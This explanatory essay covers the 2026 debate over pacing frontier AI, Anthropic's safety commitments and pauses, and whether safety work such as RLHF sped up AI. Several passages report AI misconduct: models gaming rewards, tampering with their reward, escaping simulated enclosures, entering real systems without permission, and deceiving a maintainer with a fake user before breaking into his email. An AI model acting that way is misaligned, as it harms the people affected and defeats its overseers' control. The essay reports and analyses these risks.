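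*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes a week in September in which 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. The UN secretary-general called for "responsible pacing", but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaigning think tank that wanted more than pacing. He called on every country to license AI companies, hold them liable for harm, halt recursive self-improvement and bar companies that don't comply from its market.

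The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most far-reaching American proposal. His bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban goes further than MIRI's draft treaty, which would halt development until it could proceed safely. A ban that lasted forever might itself be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because it could keep humanity from ever reaching mature technology, though a later Congress could repeal it. To become law in the first place, the bill would need Trump's signature, or two thirds of both houses to override his veto.

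Trump instead chose a voluntary accord, which he and six AI companies signed on 29 September, on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord created no binding rules, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

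In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and he welcomed a new hotline on which the United States and China would report AI incidents to each other. The only progress he could cite on the second of his three steps was the voluntary accord. He outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of self-improvement and pace the frontier as a whole. He still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

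Anthropic also made a first attempt at limiting its pace. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this almost laughable. If self-improvement took six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, the waits would total twelve weeks. The real delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

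Häggström, who wants a halt, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50, then revised that to 85 after the second essay. Either way, he says, the driver needs to stop. The comparison is good, but it doesn't quite show that only stopping will do. A car at 50 km/h needs less than a third of the braking distance of a car at 90, so slowing down is enough if the driver can see that far ahead. Amodei's case for a slowdown depends on tests revealing dangerous abilities early enough for companies to respond. Someone who expects the first clear sign to come too late has good reason to prefer a halt.

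### Less careful developers could catch up

Supporters of a slowdown often raise the best-known objection themselves. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, even though all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down.

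How much a company loses by slowing down alone depends on its lead. If it is six months ahead and halves its speed, a rival at full speed would catch up in a year. It would take longer if the rival depends on copying the leader's methods or training on its models' answers, because then the rival would slow down too. Catching up is dangerous only if the rival is less careful, which people tend to assume about their competitors.

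The usual reply is that companies and governments should slow down together and check on one another. Whether the United States and China would do so depends partly on what each would gain. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use threats to get a mutual one. Export controls on advanced chips could provide leverage, but only if Washington is willing to relax them in return for an agreement. Amodei wants cooperation with China while "holding the line on export controls", but China may see little reason to limit its own development if the controls stay in place whatever it does.

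Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, is more hopeful, arguing that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would still need enough confidence that the other was holding back. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that cooperation on the necessary scale was "highly unrealistic" in the current world. She suggested that governments could instead hold companies responsible for the risks of their technology and limit data centres' access to electricity and water. A government can do that without a treaty, but rivals elsewhere might carry on.

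### Development could move or go secret

A halt in some countries might lead companies to move to others. Companies need advanced chips and customers, so their ability to move depends largely on which countries join the halt. Few firms can make the chips, and a coalition that included those firms' home countries and the largest markets could deny chips and customers to a company that moved. The market exclusion that Aguirre proposes would have little effect if only small countries adopted it.

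Secret projects are a harder problem. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use equipment with many other uses. Anyone who cheated while everyone else paused might also take the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements before, but Anthropic notes that they took decades to build the necessary trust and infrastructure. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys verification methods that one country could use alone and others that need the other country's cooperation.

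The most promising approach is to track the chips, since large training runs need many of them in one place or closely connected. Its success depends on how much computation a dangerous system requires. If better methods halve the requirement every year, after five years a fixed cap on computation would allow someone to build a system that today takes 32 times the cap. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or stop people from finding better methods. MIRI's draft treaty therefore bans some research, which is much harder to check than the number of chips in a building because a new idea may exist only in a few researchers' heads.

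### Computing power could accumulate

Chip factories might keep running during a halt. If the largest training run normally quadruples in size every year, then after a two-year pause with no limit on chips, a company could start a run 16 times as large as the last one. Researchers would face a sudden jump in capability that would otherwise have come in stages, and the pause might hardly have delayed the most dangerous systems.

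This is a serious objection to a pause with a fixed end date and no limit on chips. It applies less to a longer halt that governments end by raising the cap in small steps. Demand for chips might also fall if nobody could use them to train a larger model, though companies would still want chips to run existing models. Companies following Amodei's plan would keep training models, so less unused capacity would build up. Even a badly designed pause would give researchers two more years to study existing models. Whether that would make up for the sudden jump depends on how much they can learn about larger models from existing ones.

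### Enforcement could concentrate power

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful companies in one country set the standards and speed limits for everyone. Amodei wanted the US government to exempt those companies from antitrust law so that they could coordinate. Huamani and Chan report that Gomez said such a small group must not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. If so, some of the plan could go ahead without one. An agreement between competitors to limit their own progress would be harder to make without an exemption, and Amodei himself expected it to raise legal difficulties.

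Some critics also doubted Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public a few days before its June statement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company does have a commercial interest in rules that keep others behind. That is a good reason to let someone else write the rules, but it isn't evidence about whether a slower race would be safer.

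Governments can also misuse the power to stop AI. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) describes how the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians, partly to protect its own surveillance. In 2026, according to Nolan, American officials restricted several new models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. The government has shown that it can hold back a frontier model, but not that it would use this power fairly if it were permanent.

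Supporters of a halt can answer that a ban on everyone favours no company and leaves officials less discretion than a system of licences or negotiated speeds. They can add that a race also concentrates power in whoever wins it. Both points are sound, but a worldwide ban would require more enforcement than anything Amodei proposes. Inspectors would need access to data centres in every major country, and someone would have to deal with a state that refused. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war. A nuclear war caused by enforcing the halt might be as grave a disaster as the one the halt was meant to prevent.

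How dangerous the power becomes depends on its design. A rule that names one activity, expires unless legislators renew it, and lets companies appeal to a court gives officials less room for abuse than a general authority to stop dangerous AI. International inspectors who answer to several governments would be harder for any one government to control. But a government that must first win a court case or persuade its partners may be too slow to stop a dangerous training run.

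### The 2023 letter

FLI published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The letter described an "out-of-control race" and proposed that companies and outside experts use the pause to develop shared safety rules.

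Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, thought that only governments could enforce the six-month pause the letter called for. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that a pause would simply benefit China. Some researchers who study AI's present harms thought the letter exaggerated what AI systems could do and drew attention away from the people those systems were already hurting. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought six months was far too short.

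Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Amodei compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could have spent the time on verification, which does not require a more capable model. Three more years would have helped with that work, since Anthropic now says that earlier verification regimes took decades to build and that "We don't have that long."

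No major company announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and Musk announced a new AI company in July. Still, six months passed without any company releasing a model clearly more capable than GPT-4. This was probably because the companies needed that long to gather the chips and prepare the next models, rather than because they had complied with the call to pause.

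Governments became more active. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies in July 2023, and in November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. These steps don't show what the letter caused, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed many officials, who might have done the same without it. Interviews with the officials could at least show whether the letter influenced them. It may also have advertised the power of the technology to investors. Ng was right that companies would not stop unless governments made them. Schmidt's prediction remains untested because nobody paused.

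## The view that the risk calls for safety work inside AI companies

Some people who want AI to advance more slowly have taken jobs at the companies developing it. They doubt that anyone will stop those companies soon, and they think the danger depends heavily on how carefully the companies' employees work. Many have joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021.

### Karnofsky's case

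Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, made the argument in his interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded that July. He thinks too many developers don't believe in the risks, or don't care about them, and would carry on whatever anyone else did. If Anthropic withdrew, he says, they would be delighted, because they would be more likely to win and find it easier to recruit. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, though he agrees that racing would be wrong in the way littering is if every company would slow down once the others did.

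He then imagined that everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He expected this would slow progress only slightly. All else equal, he would welcome the slowdown, but he thought the overall result would be bad.

On this view, a careful company at the frontier can do things that outsiders can't. It can develop safety measures easy enough that rivals adopt them, such as the classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop people from tricking its models into giving dangerous answers. It can try out policies that regulators later make compulsory, and it can study the most capable models and publish what it finds. Even with this work, Karnofsky sees no way to make the risk low unless governments hold everyone to the same rules.

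Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment of the kind he had in mind. Researchers chose 80 of the company's real training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, that let a model earn the reward by cheating. They trained a model on them and then put it through simulated emergencies and tests. The model broke out of its simulated enclosure, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Several of Anthropic's public models went through the same cybersecurity simulations and did nothing as severe. Any company that trains models this way can use the result, but outsiders could hardly have produced it without the environments. With access to them, outside researchers could have run the same experiment, so a law granting that access might achieve some of the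 same good.

### Carlsmith's decision

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy since 2019, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also thought that a wiser world would not let any company try, and that the only good excuse for trying was that someone else would do it anyway.

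He joined Anthropic because he thought working there might be the best way for him to help. He felt worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about the present one, though he noted that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He was less sure than he wanted to be that the company does more good than harm. But he didn't think his choice depended on that, because a person can do good work at an organisation that is harmful overall.

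Carlsmith also gave reasons to doubt the value of his job. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those. He worried that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, and accepted that he was adding to the problem. He was wary of any argument that relies on the company doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business, and thought a time might come when it should drop out of the race even if its competitors didn't.

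### What has to be true

The case for a careful company rests on three predictions: rivals will copy its safety measures, it will keep its promises when they become expensive, and its presence won't speed up the race by much. How much speeding up the measures can offset depends on how many rivals copy them. Suppose the risk is 20%, and the measures would lower it to 18% if every developer used them. If the developers who use them account for half of the risk, the measures lower it by one percentage point. Suppose also that each month by which the company hastens dangerous AI raises the risk by 0.2 points, because researchers have less time. The company then does good on balance if it hastens dangerous AI by less than five months. If no rival copies the measures and the company accounts for a fifth of the risk, the limit is two months.

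Those numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones. But they show that someone who doubts that rivals copy should be much less tolerant of a company that advances the frontier.

### The policy that rivals copied

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional promises, in September 2023. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to protect the model better against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

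In a review of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies had installed similar filters against bioweapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, but perhaps less than the timing suggests, because OpenAI and DeepMind were also under government pressure. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and DeepMind published its own in May 2024.

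Amodei describes another way that companies come to copy each other's practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for researchers. Recruiters at those companies could confirm or deny it, but Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way.

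The record on trying out rules for regulators is more mixed. In October 2026 a draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and is not hostile to the company, judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the bill was "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. If he is right, a firm that helped to inspire the state laws was later willing to give up many of them for a federal law of uncertain value.

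### The promise to pause

The policy did bind the company for a while. Anthropic developed its bioweapon filters to comply with it, and in May 2025 it activated the stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for its most capable models. But eight days before the activation, the company amended a footnote in the policy so that the new security standard no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its version history. The history also lists some earlier lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late, which the company thought posed minimal risk.

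Then, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the stronger measures are now in the second list. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which was enough to make the company worry and too little to persuade anyone else.
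- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. A report by the research organisation RAND had found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

GovAI says the main justification is a collective action problem. A company that stops alone may fall behind, as Anthropic argued again in June.

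In place of the old commitments, Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades itself on them. Every three to six months it also reports on the risks of its models, and outside experts must review some of these reports. The goals are not binding, but they do have substance. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic aimed to find weaknesses in its bioweapon filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It reported success in October, almost three months early. However, the company chose the goal and judged the result itself, and the goal did not require it to stop anything.

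*Time* magazine, which broke the story, asked Chris Painter, the director of METR, about the change. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Painter found it understandable and liked the public risk reports, but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without firm limits justifies one small concession after another. Engadget also linked the change to pressure from the Pentagon. Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention the Pentagon, and the timing alone is weak evidence that this pressure played a part.

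Defenders of the change point out that the policy had always allowed for revision, and that it included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic says it could have kept the promise by redefining the safeguards until they were easy to meet. Defenders think it is better to admit that a promise has become unrealistic than to keep it that way. Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would require a sacrifice, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise before that could happen.

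The critics are right about the prediction. Anthropic changed the policy before its models reached the levels it could not handle, so it didn't break its promise to pause. But someone who joined in 2023 because of that promise would have been relying on a commitment that lasted less than two and a half years. The justification for the change is also uncomfortably close to the argument for working there in the first place. If it makes sense to build dangerous AI because others will build it anyway, the same reasoning will usually justify continuing when the safeguards are late.

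Karnofsky more or less predicted this in 2025, when he was asked what should make a company halt. Speaking only for himself, he said he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, since it might lead governments and other companies to act, or they might dismiss it and carry on.

### The pauses of 2026

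Six months after it dropped the promise, Anthropic paused some training anyway. On 30 July 2026, it reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission during security tests. Britain's AI Security Institute reported another in August. Anthropic then stopped using its riskier training environments on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a monitor to block escape attempts. It had resumed most of this training by 31 August, when it disclosed the pause.

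The pause was narrower than some reports implied. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) said that the company had paused the training of unreleased models, but Anthropic's own account mentions only the higher-risk environments. The company had also taken less visible steps before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

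OpenAI had announced its own pause first. On about 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's response that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic's own pause had probably begun by then, since it lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of the month. The response can be reconciled with the pause, because Anthropic stopped less than OpenAI did, but anyone who relied on the response would have been surprised to learn of the pause.

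Supporters of the company can say that it slowed down when it saw a reason to, even though no rule forced it to. In April it had clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions. His criticism is fair, since the public learned about the pause when it was nearly over.

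A longer delay followed on 30 November, when Amodei put off training the company's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said no particular incident had prompted it. This answers one complaint about the summer's pause, that it came only after things had gone wrong. The delay was also less of a sacrifice than it might seem, since the company's shares rose on the news, eleven days after they began trading (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

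Anthropic does sometimes put safety ahead of speed. But all the delays so far have lasted weeks, and OpenAI was pausing in the summer too. Nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if safety required it to stop for a year while a rival pulled ahead, which is the situation people wanted a promise about.

### Whether the company speeds up the race

Amodei concedes that being ahead gives an AI company more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, but that its record justifies the strategy. He also says that it has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

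The argument that others would build the same systems anyway gets weaker as an AI company pulls ahead of its competitors. If the leading company closed, progress at the frontier would be delayed until the next company caught up, whereas closing a mid-ranked company would hardly slow it. By late 2026 Anthropic was at or near the front and had raised $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. It therefore needs to show more benefit from its safety work than it did as a small company that others could ignore.

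Some of the rivals have also changed what they say about racing. Karnofsky made his argument a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. Afterwards, Axios reported, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and an OpenAI researcher, Leo Gao, wrote that companies had to coordinate a slowdown in order to survive. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling it absurd to race at all costs. If they mean it, the race looks more like littering than Karnofsky believed, and by his own rule it is harder to defend a company that races.

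They may not all mean it. Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. The American government still fits Karnofsky's description. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China won't. Carlsmith's narrower claim therefore still holds, since it requires only that some developers would proceed regardless. But this is a stronger reason to keep a careful company in existence than to keep it in the lead.

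### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon reached the opposite conclusion to Carlsmith. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns most of what it knows. In a statement that Harici reprinted, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also urged other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

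The post, which reached more than 115 million views, criticized the reasoning behind Anthropic's whole enterprise, though many readers probably took it as an exposure of misconduct. Coxon, who had been at the company for four months, said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pushing ahead.

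Coxon had also written that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and whom Carlsmith had named as someone right to work there, publicly agreed that they believe this. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next ten years, a somewhat longer period than Coxon's, at more than 10%. He stayed at Anthropic while saying that it was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

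A person could consistently think that Coxon was right to leave and Hubinger is right to stay, because their jobs differ. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure took a little skill out of the race, while Hubinger works on making models safer. Karnofsky's argument covers both kinds of job, since he counts safety-minded people who work on capabilities among those whose departure would be a loss, but it is much weaker for jobs like Coxon's.

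But safety researchers also help the company by making it look responsible. Carlsmith acknowledged that taking the job would signal more approval than he felt, and he published his reservations partly to correct that. Few employees do so at such length. Working at an AI company does, however, give a person's warnings weight. Coxon would have had a far smaller audience if he had never worked at either company, as would the employees who signed the letter on pacing in July. The effect of these warnings is less clear. Amodei called for an immediate slowdown four days after Coxon resigned, but Anthropic had already said on 31 August that it would soon explain how it meant to contribute to pacing.

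### Pay and loyalty

Most employees of AI companies own shares that will probably lose value if their company gives up the race. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and 80,000 Hours notes that people therefore could not have seen him as independent wherever he worked. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still has a stake in OpenAI.

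A reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the shares gave him a conflict of interest. He decided to take them, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and freedom, and to reconsider as he learned more. Another employee said they had never consciously thought about the value of their shares when arguing for something that would cost the company money. But as a third person replied, people are often unaware of what influences them. Planning to donate the money doesn't remove the conflict either, because a donor also wants the shares to be worth more.

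Friendship and habit may sway people's judgment as much as money does. Someone whose colleagues all think the company is doing good will find it hard to conclude otherwise, as will a campaigner surrounded by people who think it is doing harm. Carlsmith had published his main views on AI risk before he joined, an unusual safeguard that lets others see whether his views drift. Anyone who takes such a job could do something similar by writing down beforehand what would make them leave.

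Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate, and thinks a company can be the best available and still "insufficient to meet the moment". In his view, opinions of Anthropic depend on how hard the safety problem is. If safety mostly requires people who care and do their jobs extremely well, the company has a reasonable chance. If it requires something nobody knows how to do, the outlook is grim whoever leads. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts the first possibility without arguing for it. Carlsmith leans towards the second but took a job at Anthropic anyway, so even people who agree about the difficulty can disagree about where to work.

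## Whether safety work has made AI more dangerous

Carlsmith and Hubinger work on safety at a company that might not exist if nobody had worried about AI. Some critics see this as part of a pattern in which people who fear AI help make it more powerful. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* is less critical, but it guesses there is a 60% chance that safety work has helped so far, which leaves a 40% chance that it has made no difference or done harm.

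### How safety work could backfire

Most of the list concerns four kinds of harm. The most familiar is capabilities spillover. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, which brings in money for the next model, and a course for safety researchers may supply AI companies with engineers. People first raised this worry about training from human feedback, and now raise it about interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, and about tests of what models can do.

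A weak safeguard that looks strong can give false reassurance, leading people to release a system they would otherwise have held back. In *Quotes*, Karnofsky describes a less obvious version, in which a promising alignment method fails after drawing researchers away from another that would have worked.

Political polarisation could make AI safety one party's cause, and the other party would then oppose it by reflex. Karnofsky thinks AI is unusually prone to this. Some people would give global health a lower priority, but hardly anyone wants the opposite of what health charities want. In AI, he says, some coalition is always trying to do the exact opposite.

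The most speculative of the four possibilities is that safety work worsens relations between people and AI. Models learn from human writing and may behave like the characters in it, so a model under constant monitoring and restraint could come to resent it or become less stable. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, strict control could wrong many of them. Researchers could test part of this by training copies of a model under different degrees of restraint and comparing their behaviour.

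A reader of the list added another danger, by analogy with computer security. Security software needs privileged access to the systems it protects, and it has a long history of introducing new weaknesses. A program that monitors AI agents could also introduce weaknesses into the systems it is meant to protect.

### The companies that concern about AI helped to found

The list's most serious example of spillover is that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Good public evidence supports this. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and in 2011 named AI as his greatest worry for the century. He and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a conference run by the institute that became MIRI. After Google bought DeepMind, Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because they did not want Google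 to build advanced AI first. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

It is harder to say what would have happened without them. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, pointed out that mainstream language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's models. Alec Radford then introduced generative pretraining at OpenAI, for reasons unrelated to alignment. On this view, the ideas and cheaper chips were coming anyway, and someone else would soon have combined them.

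But Radford worked for OpenAI, which was founded partly out of fear of AI. Google had the transformer but at first chose not to scale up language models aggressively. If Google would have stayed cautious for another two years without OpenAI, then OpenAI brought powerful AI forward considerably. The founding of such companies is therefore probably the largest spillover on the list, though nobody has a good estimate of its size. Whether it did harm on balance also depends on who would have led the field otherwise, and Karnofsky expects less careful companies would have.

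### Training from human feedback

Much of chatbots' helpfulness comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and engineers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015, as a step towards alignment, and began developing it at OpenAI in 2017, with Dario Amodei as his manager. Most researchers he talked to had thought that human ratings were too expensive to be practical. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022.

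In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended the work by arguing that researchers learn more about how human approval fails as a training signal when they build a system that relies on it. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, use many of the same techniques. He guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then to invest in it more abruptly.

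Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this was far too low. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the $10 billion would speed up AI three to five times as much as the same amount of other investment, because more of it would go directly into building general AI. Christiano thought an ordinary increase of 2–5% might speed up AI by one or two weeks, which becomes three to ten weeks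 with Habryka's multiplier. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had intensified the race much more than this.

They still disagreed about how much of the effect came from RLHF. Christiano thought that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people had not realised how good language models had become. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which he considered too badly behaved to be a viable product. He believed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF. If so, Sydney's behaviour would be good evidence that RLHF was important, but he was relying on someone else's guess about how it was trained.

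They also disagreed about whether someone else would have done the work. Christiano expected that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done the same or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would help commercialise AI.

Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. This argument overlooks RLHF's benefits and the value of having the method sooner. But defenders who say that others would have developed RLHF anyway must discount its benefits as well as its harm. If someone else would have developed it a year later, Christiano's work hastened the commercial gains by at most a year and gave safety researchers at most a year's head start.

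### Christiano's warning in 2026

In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called the odds "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes how he sees training as rewarding models for high scores instead of for really helping people, and the models as learning to game the grading. In his example, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a task during a safety evaluation. It then created a false user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email.

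He went into more detail on a podcast. He thinks that better grading will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms, including those for reinforcement learning, until they can prevent theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thought the security work might take six to twelve months.

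Christiano's warning is consistent with his view since 2015 that simple versions of RLHF would run into trouble, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI's actions and a system might behave well until it could do serious harm. Today's agents also earn rewards for completing simulated tasks, not just for pleasing human raters. But the warning weakens his case for RLHF, which he had justified largely as groundwork for better methods. Nine years after he began at OpenAI, he doesn't think any of those methods is likely to work. His defenders can reply that researchers now have realistic failures to study, as he had hoped, though they may have little time to do so.

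### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, makes a more general argument that safety research can do harm by succeeding:

1. Company leaders and policymakers understand some safety problems and will probably hold back a system until those problems appear solved. Dai calls these problems "legible".
2. They don't understand or notice other, "illegible" problems, and may release the system anyway.
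3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward.
4. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.

Suppose researchers need four years to solve the visible problems and eight to solve the hidden ones. Leaders release the system after four years, which is four years too soon. If extra staff solve the visible problems in two years, the release comes six years too soon. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems may have negative value, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

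Dai's example of a legible problem is a model that helps terrorists make biological weapons. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists problems that Dai considers harder for leaders to see, such as the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking safety seriously and the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research.

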